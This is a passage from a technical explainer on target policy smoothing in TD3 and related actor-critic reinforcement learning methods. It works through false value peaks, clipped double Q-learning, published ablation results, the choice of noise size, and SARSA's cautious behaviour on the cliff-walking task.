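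The second case also qualifies a claim by Fujimoto and colleagues that smoothing enforces the idea that similar actions should have similar values. Smoothing does this directly for the next action inside the target, but only indirectly for the action whose value the critic is learning. Two similar actions usually lead to similar next states, where the target actor chooses slightly different actions. Without smoothing, one of these next actions may fall on a narrow peak and the other beside it, which gives the two original actions very different targets. Smoothing brings these targets closer together, so the critic is less likely to learn a sharp difference between the original actions.

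Blondé and colleagues also found that smoothing alone did not make their imitation learning method stable. The method builds on DDPG and includes both clipped double Q-learning and target policy smoothing. Its agent learns to imitate an expert without rewards from the environment. Instead, a separate network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's states and actions from the agent's, and the agent receives more reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's.

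In simulated robot tasks, agents trained without a slope penalty on the discriminator earned almost no reward, while agents trained with it performed nearly as well as the expert. The penalty improved performance substantially in every task except the easiest, balancing a double pendulum. An older version of the method, which does not learn values by bootstrapping, could reach peak performance without the penalty. Blondé and colleagues explain that a discriminator that overfits to the expert's data produces narrow peaks in the reward, which bootstrapping passes on to the critic.

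This fits the structure of the target, because smoothing averages the value of the next action but not the reward r. A false peak in the reward therefore enters the target in full. The experiment provides less evidence about how useful smoothing is in ordinary control tasks, where the reward function is fixed. Both the failed and the successful agents used smoothing, so the comparison shows that smoothing was insufficient but not how much it contributed.

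### A visual check in spacecraft control

In *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) compared training with and without smoothing on a simulated spacecraft. The task was to stabilise the spacecraft's orientation after it had captured a piece of debris, starting from a rotation of 20 degrees. Their algorithm, action-dependent heuristic dynamic programming, has an actor and a critic like DDPG, but the critic estimates future costs and the actor is trained to reduce them.

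Two of their four variants differed only in smoothing. The noise had a standard deviation of 5% of the torque limit, or σ = 0.05 for actions scaled to [−1, 1], a quarter of TD3's setting. Liu and colleagues recorded the critic's parameters after each of 100 training episodes and found the two directions in which the parameters varied most. They then plotted the critic's squared error across the plane formed by these directions. Without smoothing, the surface had a very sharp, narrow peak. With smoothing, it was rounder, which Liu and colleagues attribute to averaging the targets over nearby actions.

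The plots are weak evidence for the calculations above because they show how the loss changes with the critic's parameters, and a sharp peak there need not correspond to a sharp peak in the estimated value as the action changes. A direct check would plot the critic's estimate against the action in the same states, with and without smoothing. The study also covers only one small control task and reports no repeated runs, so some of the difference between the surfaces may be due to chance.

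In all four variants, the torques stayed close to their limits and the spacecraft never stabilised. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the actor's loss surface, which was much steeper in one direction than in the other with or without smoothing.

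## Which value errors can the policy still exploit?

TD3 adds smoothing noise only to the learning target. The actor is still trained to maximize the unsmoothed critic's value estimate, so it can move toward a false peak in that estimate at the current state. Smoothing mainly limits how much of the peak's error passes into the values of earlier states.

Clipped double Q-learning has the same limitation, because the actor is trained to maximize only the first critic's value estimate. The actor therefore moves toward a false peak in that estimate even if the second critic has no peak there.

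### One false peak through two updates

Let B be the state with the false peak from the first section. Every action in B has a true value of 10, but the critic's estimate rises to 15 at a peak near action 0.3, and the peak is 0.1 wide at half its height. The agent reaches B from state A, and the actor currently chooses action 0.27 in B.

The first step is an actor update on B. At 0.27 the critic's estimate is about 13.9 and rises by about 65 per unit of action, so the actor, and later the target actor, moves to the top of the peak, as it would in DDPG.

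The critic is then updated on a record that leads from A to B with a reward of 0. The correct target is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. The target is 14.85 without smoothing and averages 10.93 with it.

Suppose another action in A leads to state C, also with a reward of 0, and the critic correctly values every action in C at 12. Going to C is then worth 11.88. Without smoothing, the critic values going to B at 14.85 and wrongly ranks it above C. Smoothing lowers that value to 10.93, which corrects the ranking in A, but the actor still chooses the action at the false peak in B.

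The actor's mistake in B does no harm here, because all actions in B are equally good. If 0.3 made the robot fall and had a true value of 0, smoothing would not move the actor away from it, and only new experience near 0.3 could.

Smoothing also helps less one step further back. If a wide range of actions in A leads to B, the critic overrates all of them by about 1.03. Noise rarely moves the target action in A outside that range, so the targets for the state before A are still about 1.02 too high. Averaging reduces the error from the narrow peak once, and after that only the discount factor reduces it.

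### Smoothing the critic that the actor climbs

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*, developed a method in which the actor climbs a smoothed surface. Their policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s), which sets the spread of the draws. They define the smoothed action value as

Q̃(s, a) = ∫ N(ã | a, Σ(s)) Q(s, ã) dã

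This is the expected return if the agent draws its first action from a normal distribution centred on a and then follows the policy. Its relation to the ordinary Q-function is

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γQ̃(s′, μ(s′)) ]

If the covariance is fixed at σ² for each action component, this identity also describes TD3, apart from the clips and the two critics. TD3's noisy target estimates the right-hand side, so its critic learns the left-hand side, which is the value of taking an action without noise now and noisy actions afterwards. TD3 therefore trains its actor to increase Q, whereas Nachum and colleagues train theirs to increase Q̃.

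Their algorithm, Smoothie, learns Q̃ directly. For each record (s, ã, r, s′), it draws a "phantom action" a from a normal distribution centred on the recorded action ã. It then trains Q̃(s, a) towards r + γQ̃′(s′, μ′(s′)), where Q̃′ and μ′ are target networks. The noise changes which action's value the critic learns, but no noise is added to the target. Over many records, the estimate at a becomes a weighted average of the targets from nearby recorded actions.

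The weights should correct for how often each action appears in the replay buffer. In practice, Smoothie omits this correction on the assumption that the buffer covers the actions nearly evenly. Where coverage is uneven, the average is biased towards the actions the agent took most often.

In Smoothie, the noise changes the input of the network being trained, so the regression argument that Blondé and colleagues applied to TD3 also applies. Small noise in Smoothie can reasonably be read as a penalty on steep slopes, but this interpretation fails for TD3.

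The actor moves μ(s) up the slope of Q̃. In the example above, averaging with a standard deviation of 0.2 reduces the slope at 0.27 from 65 to about 0.7. The slope still points towards the false peak, but a modest real difference between actions can now outweigh it. Smoothie also learns how widely to spread its actions, using the rule

∂Q̃/∂Σ = ½ · ∂²Q̃/∂a²

The spread shrinks where the surface curves downwards, as at a hilltop, and grows where it curves upwards, as in a valley. A further penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a slowly updated copy of itself.

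The calculation behind this protection assumes that the network represents Q̃ exactly, but the network has its own errors, and the actor follows the network's gradient without further averaging. Nachum and colleagues expected Q̃ to be easier to learn because it is smoother, but they called for further investigation. The policy can also weaken the averaging around a peak in value by narrowing its own spread there, which TD3 prevents by keeping σ fixed.

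Nachum and colleagues first tested Smoothie on a task with one state, a one-dimensional action and two reward peaks of different heights. Both Smoothie and DDPG started on the lower peak. DDPG explored widely enough for its critic to learn about the higher peak, but stayed on the lower one because its actor followed only the local slope. Smoothie widened the spread of its actions as it moved to the higher peak, then narrowed it once there. The task shows that smoothing can help an actor leave a poor optimum, but it doesn't test resistance to false peaks, because both peaks were real.

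On simulated robot tasks, with six runs per method and the best settings for each, Smoothie matched or outperformed DDPG on every task. The advantage was slight on Swimmer and Ant but much larger on Walker2d, Humanoid and Hopper, where the average reward doubled. But Smoothie also learned its own exploration noise and used the penalty on policy changes, and the penalty alone improved results considerably on Hopper and Humanoid. The experiments didn't include TD3, so they cannot show whether smoothing the actor's surface works better than smoothing the target.

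### Later methods that change the actor's update

*Distributions as Actions* (He, Mahmood and White, 2025) builds a related method on TD3. The critic takes the parameters of an action distribution, such as its mean and standard deviation, and estimates the average value of actions drawn from it. The actor adjusts those parameters to increase this estimate. He et al. note that the extra inputs can make the critic harder to learn, which may cancel some of the benefit.

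In *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2024) keep the ordinary critic but estimate its slope from its values at two points instead of taking the derivative at one action. In the example, using the actions 0.07 and 0.47, which are 0.2 to either side of 0.27, gives a slope of almost zero because both lie outside the false peak. They report that their algorithm matched and often exceeded the leading methods.

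Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, add noise in both places. Their algorithm, Soft DDPG, uses a noisy next action in the target, much as TD3 does but with one critic and no noise clip. It then updates the actor with

∇θ J = E[ (1/σ²) · ∇θ π(s) · (ã − π(s)) · Q(s, ã) ], with ã drawn from N(π(s), σ²)

Here θ denotes the actor's parameters. The update pulls the policy towards sampled actions in proportion to their estimated values. On average it follows the slope of the smoothed critic, without using the critic's derivative. Estimates from single draws are very noisy, though. If the critic gives every action a value of 10, the true slope is zero, but at σ = 0.2 the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 per unit of action. Soft DDPG can average several draws to reduce this noise.

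Na and Lee compared Soft DDPG with DDPG on seven tasks, with five runs each. With the usual rewards, DDPG did better on five of the tasks. On HalfCheetah, for example, its average return was 4,276, against 189 for Soft DDPG. Soft DDPG did better on the other two, Ant (3,742 against 1,704) and balancing a double pendulum (9,343 against 280). When they changed the rewards to discrete steps, Soft DDPG had the higher average on six of the seven tasks, though some gains were small, such as 22 against 15 on Hopper.

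They attribute the losses with ordinary rewards to the bias that smoothing introduces, but noise in the actor's update could also have contributed. No version smoothed only the target or only the actor's update, so the two effects can't be separated. The results do show that extending TD3's smoothing to the actor has drawbacks.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Averaging over nearby actions removes only errors that vary within the range of the noise. In the bump calculation, an error five times as wide as the noise kept about 98% of its height. If the critic overrates every action near the policy by 5, the average is also too high by 5. More noise would reduce wider errors, but it would also flatten more of the true differences in value between actions.

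TD3 relies on clipped double Q-learning for these broad errors. In the Hopper and Walker2d measurements described in the first section, Fujimoto and colleagues found that it greatly reduced DDPG's overestimation. It works to the extent that the two critics disagree. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation e, the smaller estimate is on average 0.56e below their shared mean. If both critics are too high by 5 on average, with independent errors of standard deviation 2, the smaller estimate is still too high by about 3.9 on average, because taking the minimum cannot remove the part of the error that both critics share.

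Smoothing also doesn't average out errors that vary from state to state, because it changes the next action but leaves the next state s′ fixed. If the critic overrates every action by the same amount in an unusual state, such as a robot leaning at an angle it has seldom reached, adding noise to the action leaves the overestimate unchanged. A random environment provides some averaging because one action can lead to several next states, but a deterministic simulator provides none because each action leads to only one.

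Taking the smaller of the two critics' estimates gives some protection here too. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that it favours states with less variable value estimates, which should make policy updates safer. If the critics' errors are independent, taking the minimum lowers the value estimate by about 2.3 on average for a state whose estimates have a standard deviation of 4, and by about 0.6 for one with a standard deviation of 1. But if both critics extrapolate to an unfamiliar state in the same way, they produce similar wrong values, and taking the minimum changes little.

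When actions are missing from the data, smoothing averages over several unsupported value estimates instead of using one. Further experience can correct these estimates, but an agent that learns from a fixed dataset gets no new experience.

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this failure with a fixed dataset. It uses the critic's slope to steer flow policies, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small steps. One way of computing the slope produced actions with the highest estimated values of any method tested, but those actions were also the farthest from the ones in the dataset and did not perform well. The experiment didn't involve TD3, but it shows that an actor can exploit a critic by choosing actions much farther from the data than small noise around its action would reach.

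The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the actions in the data, though this limits how much it can improve. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) analyses policies that multiply each action's probability under a base policy by a factor that grows exponentially with βQ, where Q is the critic's value for the action and β controls its influence. If the critic's error is at most ε, the probability of an action can be wrong by a factor of up to exp(2βε). For ε = 0.5, this is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 10. A small β limits this error, but the policy then improves little even when the critic is accurate.

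The mismatch can arise while an agent is still collecting data, because its actor changes faster than the contents of the buffer. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) examines critics that use batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics from the data. When those statistics come from recorded actions, the critic can misestimate the value of the current actor's actions, which leads to harmful actor updates. The paper addresses this by including recorded state-action pairs in the batch when the critic evaluates the actor's actions.

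### When the narrow peak is real

Some tasks have a narrow range of actions that really are much better than the rest. Suppose a robot in state P is about to insert a peg into a hole. Actions within 0.05 of the best one are worth 10, and all others are worth 0. With σ = 0.2, only about 20% of smoothing draws land in that range, so the average value of P in the target is about 2. If another choice leads to a state worth 4 whatever the robot does there, the critic learns a higher value for that state than for P, even though P is worth 10 to a robot that acts precisely.

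The actor could still find the right action in P, because the critic values it maximizes there are not averaged over actions. The harm occurs in earlier states, where the policy learns to avoid P.

Na and Lee give a bound on how far smoothing can shift the values of a given policy. For m action components, the largest difference between the original and smoothed Q-functions is at most

γLσ√m / (1 − γ)

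where L limits how steeply the smoothed Q-function can change with the action. The bound grows in proportion to both the noise and the steepness, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99, σ = 0.2 and one action component, it allows a difference of 19.8L. It also assumes that rewards change gradually with the action, so it doesn't cover the peg example, where the value jumps from 0 to 10.

Smoothing the value estimates that the actor follows can make a narrow optimum easier to find. Na and Lee constructed a task with one state and a reward of 1 only for actions in a narrow interval around 0.5. If the interval extends 0.05 to either side, the true reward is flat around an action of 0.2, so its gradient doesn't show the actor which way to move. Smoothing the reward with σ = 0.2 gives it a slope of about 0.5 at that action, rising towards the rewarded interval. In their experiment, DDPG's critic varied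 irregularly across the actions, while Soft DDPG's critic showed the rewarded region more clearly.

In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) removed target policy smoothing from their method, SAVO. They argued that when neighbouring actions have very different values, noise in the target could hide differences that matter. SAVO extends TD3 with several actors. The first is trained to maximise the critic's value estimate, as in TD3. Each later actor maximises a modified version of the estimates, in which every value below the best found so far is raised to that level. This removes lower peaks where the actor might get stuck. The agent then takes the proposed action with the highest value estimate from the original critic.

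In some tasks, nearby actions often have different effects. In a restricted version of Hopper, the simulator replaces torques with zero unless they fall inside certain randomly placed spheres. In a recommendation task, the agent outputs a point in a continuous space and the system recommends the nearest of 10,000 items. A little noise can therefore reduce a working torque to zero or change which item is recommended.

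Jain and colleagues compared SAVO with a version that restored smoothing, using seven tasks and ten runs per task. SAVO performed better overall without smoothing, and they list removing it among the method's most important features. They attribute the difference to smoothing making the learned values inaccurate where actions near the target action had different values. They didn't test this explanation in the comparison, because they measured performance and not the critic's errors.

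The result is somewhat surprising, because choosing the highest-rated of several proposals should make SAVO more prone to exploit false peaks. On these tasks, the harm smoothing did by hiding real differences apparently outweighed any protection it provided. SAVO kept the two critics, which may have provided enough protection.

The experiment doesn't show that plain TD3 would improve without smoothing, even on the same tasks. Jain and colleagues never compared TD3 with and without smoothing, and they don't say whether their TD3 baseline used it. Their list of settings also omits the size of the noise they added back, so a smaller σ might have done less harm.

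SAC, which trains its actor to increase an average over sampled actions, did better than TD3 on some restricted tasks and worse on others, so averaging on the actor's side did not reliably solve these value landscapes either. On the standard versions of the robot tasks, SAVO and most of the simpler methods performed about equally well. Jain and colleagues plotted the value surfaces for standard Hopper and found a large region of good actions with a clear slope leading to it, so smoothing would obscure less real detail there.

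## Does smoothing improve learning, and how much noise is right?

SAVO performed better without smoothing on several tasks, but in those tasks a small change in an action can completely change its effect. For ordinary robot tasks, the most direct evidence comes from the ablation study in the original TD3 paper, which added or removed parts of the algorithm to find out how much each one contributes.

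### The original ablation

Fujimoto and colleagues tested TD3's components on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, a four-legged robot. They trained each version of the algorithm ten times, for a million steps each, with different random seeds. Every 5,000 steps, they measured the average return over ten episodes without exploration noise. A version's score is the average of its last ten measurements across all ten runs. The score covers only about the last 50,000 steps, so a run that learns well but collapses before the end lowers it.

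All the versions start from the same retuned DDPG, which has a new network architecture and new settings. The study includes all eight combinations of clipped double Q-learning, delayed actor updates and smoothing, so it contains four pairs of versions that differ only in smoothing. Each cell gives the score without smoothing, followed by the score with it:

| Other components | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
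|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8,401 → 9,023 | 1,062 → 908 | 2,362 → 2,961 | 564 → 872 |
| Delayed actor updates | 7,589 → 9,793 | 1,465 → 1,837 | 2,460 → 2,579 | 896 → 850 |
| Clipped double Q-learning | 6,470 → 9,591 | 1,134 → 2,407 | 3,979 → 4,696 | 3,819 → 3,754 |
| Both (full TD3) | 8,988 → 9,533 | 2,393 → 3,305 | 4,034 → 4,565 | 4,155 → 4,185 |

Removing smoothing from full TD3 lowered the score by 28% on Hopper, 12% on Walker2d, 6% on HalfCheetah and less than 1% on Ant.

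On HalfCheetah, smoothing mattered much more when one of the other components was missing. Clipped double Q-learning alone reduced the score of the retuned DDPG from 8,401 to 6,470, and adding smoothing then raised it to 9,591. All four versions with smoothing scored higher than all four without it, though the smallest gap was only 36 points. On Hopper, smoothing alone lowered the score slightly, but it added about 900 to 1,300 points to the versions with clipped double Q-learning.

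On Ant, scores stayed below 900 without clipped double Q-learning and above 3,700 with it, regardless of which other components were used. Critic errors that were mostly too broad for averaging to remove could explain this, but the study did not measure their breadth.

Averaging the four comparisons for each component gives its overall effect on the score:

| Component added | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
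|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | +1,623 | +601 | +492 | +57 |
| Delayed actor updates | +604 | +872 | −90 | +269 |
| Clipped double Q-learning | −56 | +992 | +1,728 | +3,183 |

Of TD3's three components, smoothing had the largest average effect on HalfCheetah and the smallest on Hopper and Ant. But these averages include incomplete versions of TD3, so the comparison with full TD3 is a better guide for someone already using it.

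Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that each component's importance varies by task and that one component alone usually makes little difference. They also state that the full algorithm outperforms every other combination in most tasks. Among the eight combinations, full TD3 scored highest on Hopper and Ant. The version without delayed updates did slightly better than full TD3 on Walker2d, as did two incomplete versions on HalfCheetah.

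### Are the differences larger than chance?

The paper gives no spread between runs for the ablation scores, so small differences are hard to judge. It does give the standard deviation between runs for full TD3's best average returns: about 859 on HalfCheetah, 115 on Hopper, 540 on Walker2d and 1,000 on Ant. If the ablation scores varied by the same amount s, the difference between two ten-run averages would have a standard error of

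s · √(2/10) ≈ 0.45s

The gain from including smoothing in full TD3 would then be about 1.4 standard errors on HalfCheetah, 2.2 on Walker2d, less than 0.1 on Ant and about 18 on Hopper. The Hopper figure is probably far too high. Final scores are likely to vary more than best scores, because a late collapse lowers a run's final score without changing its best score. TD3 may also be less consistent without smoothing. But even if the standard deviation on Hopper were 800, the gain there would still be about 2.5 standard errors.

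Smoothing raised the score in 13 of the 16 comparisons. If it had no effect and the comparisons were independent, 13 or more would favour it only about 1% of the time. So smoothing probably helped on average in these tasks. The evidence that it helped full TD3 is good on Hopper, weaker on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and absent on Ant.

The scores reflect both how well a version learned and whether it kept what it had learned. On Hopper, the retuned DDPG reached a best average return of 1,860, but its average over the last ten measurements was 1,062, or 43% lower. Full TD3 averaged 3,305 over its last ten measurements, 7% below its best of 3,564. The paper lists best returns only for versions with all three components or none of them, so we can't tell how much smoothing contributed to TD3's smaller drop.

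The ablation also does not show why smoothing helped, because it measured returns and not the critics' errors. The gains are consistent with protection against narrow peaks but do not confirm it.

### Would more draws per target help?

Pan, Cai and Huang (2020), in *Softmax Deep Double Deterministic Policy Gradients*, tested a variant of TD3, called TD3-K, that uses K noise draws per target instead of one. It averages each target critic's estimates over the K noisy actions and then takes the smaller average:

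y = r + γ · min( (1/K) Σⱼ Q′₁(s′, ãⱼ), (1/K) Σⱼ Q′₂(s′, ãⱼ) )

With K = 50, the standard deviation due to the noise falls by a factor of √50, or about 7. For a false peak of height 10 and width 0.02, it would fall from about 2.5 to 0.35.

On HalfCheetah, with five runs per method, TD3-K slightly outperformed TD3 for some large values of K. It also did better on MoveCar, a task with one-dimensional states and actions, where Pan and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times. In MoveCar, a car starts at position 8 on a line from 0 to 10 and can earn a reward of 1 per step near position 9 or travel further to earn 2 per step near position 1.

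The small gain on HalfCheetah suggests that the variation from using a single noise draw is not a serious problem there. But TD3-K also changes the average target. Suppose the first critic values two noisy actions at 50 and 40, and the second values them at 42 and 48. TD3 takes the smaller value for each action, 42 and 40, so its targets average 41. TD3-K averages each critic's values first, gets 45 for both, and uses 45. Taking the minimum after averaging never gives a lower result than taking it before, so some of TD3-K's advantage may come from less underestimation rather than less noise.

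Pan and colleagues' main algorithm, SD3, replaces the plain average with a softmax average, which weights each action in proportion to exp(βQ). At β = 0, all actions in the sampled range count equally. As β grows, actions with higher estimates count for more. At very large β, the result approaches the maximum, which would let a narrow peak dominate the target again. SD3 clearly outperformed TD3-K on both HalfCheetah and MoveCar. On HalfCheetah, it also outperformed a version of itself that used a plain average, and an intermediate value of β worked best.

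These results suggest that TD3's plain average, combined with the smaller of two critics' estimates, can make the targets too low. Pan and colleagues measured a large underestimation in TD3 on Hopper and Walker2d, and a smaller error in SD3. Part of SD3's advantage over TD3 comes from its second actor, since adding one to TD3 also improved performance on HalfCheetah. The comparison with the plain-average version of SD3 therefore isolates the effect of the weighting better.

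Using 50 draws instead of one increased SD3's running time by only 3.28% on average, because the extra draws require more target critic evaluations but no additional updates.

### Smoothing in other algorithms

*Estimating Reaction Barriers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pal, 2024) added smoothing and delayed actor updates to SAC. The agent moves a point from one stable state to another across a two-dimensional energy surface, a standard test case in chemistry. The reward at each step is the negative of the energy, which encourages the agent to find a path over a low barrier. Adding smoothing on top of SAC's own random sampling raised the average return from 8,082 to 8,651, a gain of 7%.

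The gain is difficult to interpret. The standard deviations, 10 without smoothing and 107 with it, measure variation over the last 100 training steps, not between runs, and Pal does not state the number of runs per setting. The same table lists a return of 7,994 for an actor delay of eight updates, although this appears to be the same tuned algorithm that scored 8,651. This unexplained gap of 657 is larger than the apparent gain of 569 from smoothing.

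A higher return also does not necessarily mean a better path. Pal observed that agents could collect extra reward by staying near the destination, where the energy is low, without reaching it and ending the episode. The ablation compares the versions' returns, not the barrier heights they found.

Saglam and Kozat (2022), in *Deep Intrinsically Motivated Exploration in Continuous Control*, include what they call target smoothing in another ablation, but they replace the random noise with a learned change to the action. Their method, DISCOVER, trains an extra network, the explorer, to push actions in directions where the critic's prediction errors are large. In the version based on TD3, the agent executes the changed actions, and a slowly updated copy of the explorer changes the next action in the learning target:

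ã = π′(s′) + λξ′(s′)

Here ξ′(s′) is the output of the explorer's copy, and λ controls the size of the change. The ablation removes this change from the target. With ten runs per version, a million training steps and λ = 0.3, the scores were:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Hopper | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DISCOVER | 9,939 | 3,350 | 4,942 | 134 |
| No change to the target action | 8,796 | 2,953 | 4,857 | 113 |
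| No explorer (λ = 0) | 8,854 | 3,042 | 4,994 | 105 |

The full method scored about 13% higher than the version with an unchanged target action on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, but only 2% higher on Hopper. The paper gives no spread for these scores.

The explorer always gives the same output for the same state between training updates, so it moves the target to a single other action instead of averaging over nearby ones. The experiment is only indirect evidence about TD3's random noise.

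DISCOVER's gains may instead come from having the critic learn about the actions the agent takes while exploring. Changing only the executed actions gave scores close to those at λ = 0, so the explorer contributed little through exploration alone. Scores on HalfCheetah and Humanoid rose only when the target included the change too, and most of the gain on Swimmer also came from that addition.

### Training the critic's slope directly

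Smoothing affects the slope that the actor follows only through the values the critic learns. In *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) train the slope directly. They calculate how the return changes with the action, using a learned model of the environment that predicts the next state and reward. Their critic learns to match the distribution of both returns and slopes.

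They prove that the error in the actor's update is at most

L / (1 − γ)

times the average distance between the true and estimated distributions of slopes, where L limits how quickly the policy's actions change with its parameters. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 100L, so even modest slope errors could matter. An accurate slope would also help with false peaks at the current state, which TD3's smoothing does not hide from the actor.

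The method matched its baselines, which included a variant of TD3, on the standard versions of six robot tasks, with ten runs each. More accurate slopes may therefore do little to improve learning on these tasks, although errors in the learned model could also have limited the gain.

Debes and Tuytelaars correct overestimation differently from TD3. They draw samples from two critics, discard the highest and combine the rest into a target. In an ablation, removing this correction made learning less stable and lowered performance. The original TD3 study also found large benefits from correcting overestimation, especially on Walker2d and Ant.

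### Choosing the size of the noise

Published settings vary widely. Pan and colleagues kept TD3's σ = 0.2 and c = 0.5 for their sampled actions, Pal doubled both, and Liu and colleagues used σ = 0.05 in their spacecraft study.

Too little noise leaves false peaks in the targets, while too much lowers the value of states that require precise actions. The formulas for bumps and curvature can be combined to compare the two effects. The second column below shows how much of a false peak of width 0.05 remains at its centre. The third shows how much smoothing lowers a real maximum where the value is 100 − 5x², with x the distance from the best action. The last column assumes that every later state has an equally sharp maximum, so that the loss recurs at every step and adds up to γ/(1 − γ) = 99 times the one-step loss:

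| σ | False peak remaining | Loss at a real maximum | Accumulated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71% | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 24% | 0.20 | 19.8 |
| 0.4 | 12% | 0.80 | 79.2 |

These figures are for one action component, without either clip. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.4 halves what remains of the false peak but quadruples the loss at the real maximum. Once σ is well above the width of the false peaks, more noise adds little protection, while the loss grows rapidly. The loss does the most harm when it differs between states.

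A larger σ can still be reasonable if individual actions have small effects. In Pal's task, an action of 1 moves the point by only 0.01 in each coordinate, so noise with σ = 0.4 typically moves it by 0.004 on an energy surface about 3 units wide. The true value should barely change over that distance, which leaves more room to average out the critic's errors. The same σ could be far too large for a robot that has to place its foot precisely in one step.

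The loss at a real maximum also grows with the number of action components. If the value has the same curvature in every component, the one-step loss at σ = 0.2 is 0.2 for one component and 3.4 for Humanoid's 17. The noise moves the whole action further too, typically by about 0.82 with 17 components and 0.49 with six. Reducing σ to about 0.12 for Humanoid would bring the distance back to 0.49, but it would weaken the protection against errors that depend on only one component.

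In the original ablation, adding smoothing to the rest of TD3 produced the largest percentage gain on Hopper, which has three action components, and the smallest on Ant, which has eight. HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which have six each, fell in between. This is consistent with larger action spaces needing less noise per component, but four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and these also differ in many other ways.

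The scale of the actions matters too. Saglam and Kozat note that actions range from −0.4 to 0.4 in Humanoid and from −1 to 1 in their other tasks. Without rescaling, σ = 0.2 would be a quarter of Humanoid's range instead of a tenth, and noise clipped at c = 0.5 could move an action from the centre past either limit. Keeping the original proportions would require σ = 0.08 and c = 0.2. Pan and colleagues found that TD3 almost failed on Humanoid with its default settings. Their tuned settings for Humanoid changed the batch size, networks and learning rates but kept the listed noise values of 0.2 and 0.5.

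DISCOVER's results show that performance can fall sharply when action changes become too large. On HalfCheetah, the score dropped from 9,939 at λ = 0.3 to 7,955 at 0.6 and 4,595 at 0.9. On Hopper, it fell only from 4,942 to 4,720 at λ = 0.6, but then dropped to 394 at 0.9. These figures do not establish a limit for σ, because λ also controls the changes to the actions the agent executes. Testing σ would require keeping the exploration noise fixed and varying only the target noise.

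### What changes when the noise clip is smaller?

At TD3's and Pal's settings, the clipping limit c is 2.5 times the noise's standard deviation σ, so few draws are clipped. Raising c would change little, but lowering it substantially would change the shape of the noise distribution as well as the size of the noise. With σ = 0.2 and c = 0.1, about 31% of draws are exactly 0.1 above the target action and another 31% are exactly 0.1 below it.

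The smaller clip still removes about 90% of the height of a false peak of width 0.02 centred on the target action, as c = 0.5 does, because it does not bring any more draws close to the centre. It also reduces the loss at the real maximum in the earlier example from about 0.2 to 0.04, because no draw moves the action by more than 0.1.

However, the protection is less even. A false peak of width 0.1 keeps about 70% of its height, compared with about 45% at the original clip. A narrow peak exactly 0.1 from the target action adds about 35% of its height to the average target, compared with 9% at the original clip, because many draws land exactly there. Peaks to one side of the target action may matter less, since the actor tends to move its actions towards the top of a peak, but the target actor can still pass through positions beside a peak as it follows the actor.

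Lowering c therefore has a different effect from lowering σ. If false peaks are much narrower than the real optima, a small clip with a moderate σ could remove most of the error while barely flattening the real optima. If their widths are similar, neither setting can smooth away the false peaks without also flattening the real optima.

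## Why might smoothing produce safer behaviour in stochastic environments?

If something disturbs the agent's actions, states that require precise actions deserve a lower value. Smoothing lowers the value of these states, which has so far been treated as a drawback but is appropriate in this case. Fujimoto and colleagues briefly argue that policies based on the value estimates of SARSA, an older algorithm, tend to be safer because those estimates give higher values to actions that still work when perturbed. Smoothing gives TD3 a similar learning target, so they suggest it may also help in "stochastic domains with failure cases". They offer this as an intuition, without a proof.

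This argument is separate from the one about false peaks, which are errors in the critic. Here the critic may be perfectly accurate, and smoothing changes which policy it ranks highest. Later descriptions don't always distinguish the two arguments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), for example, attributes better robustness to the critic learning values over a neighbourhood of actions instead of sharp peaks. That explains why the critic's errors do less damage, but it doesn't show that the robot will stay further from a ledge.

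### SARSA and the cliff

SARSA and Q-learning differ in the next action they use in the learning target:

Q-learning: y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′

SARSA: y = r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

SARSA is named after the five quantities in its update (s, a, r, s′ and a′), where a′ is the next action the agent actually takes. An agent that explores sometimes takes a bad next action, and SARSA's values reflect the lower returns that follow. Q-learning's values don't, because its target always uses the next action with the highest estimated value.

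Cliff walking, a standard textbook task, shows the difference this makes. An agent crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, and the ten squares between the corners are a cliff. Each ordinary step earns −1. Stepping onto a cliff square earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top of the grid takes 17. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but 10% of the time it picks one of the four directions at random.

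On a square beside the cliff, the chance of a random step over the edge is 0.1/4 = 2.5%. Over ten such squares, the chance of falling is about 22%, for an expected loss of about 22 points, whereas the longest detour loses only four points. Q-learning still learns the edge route, which would be best if the agent stopped exploring, so the agent keeps falling off. SARSA learns the longer route and gets more reward per episode during training. If exploration gradually falls to zero, both algorithms end up on the edge route.

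SARSA's caution therefore pays only while the noise continues. Without exploration, the top route earns −17 and the edge route −13.

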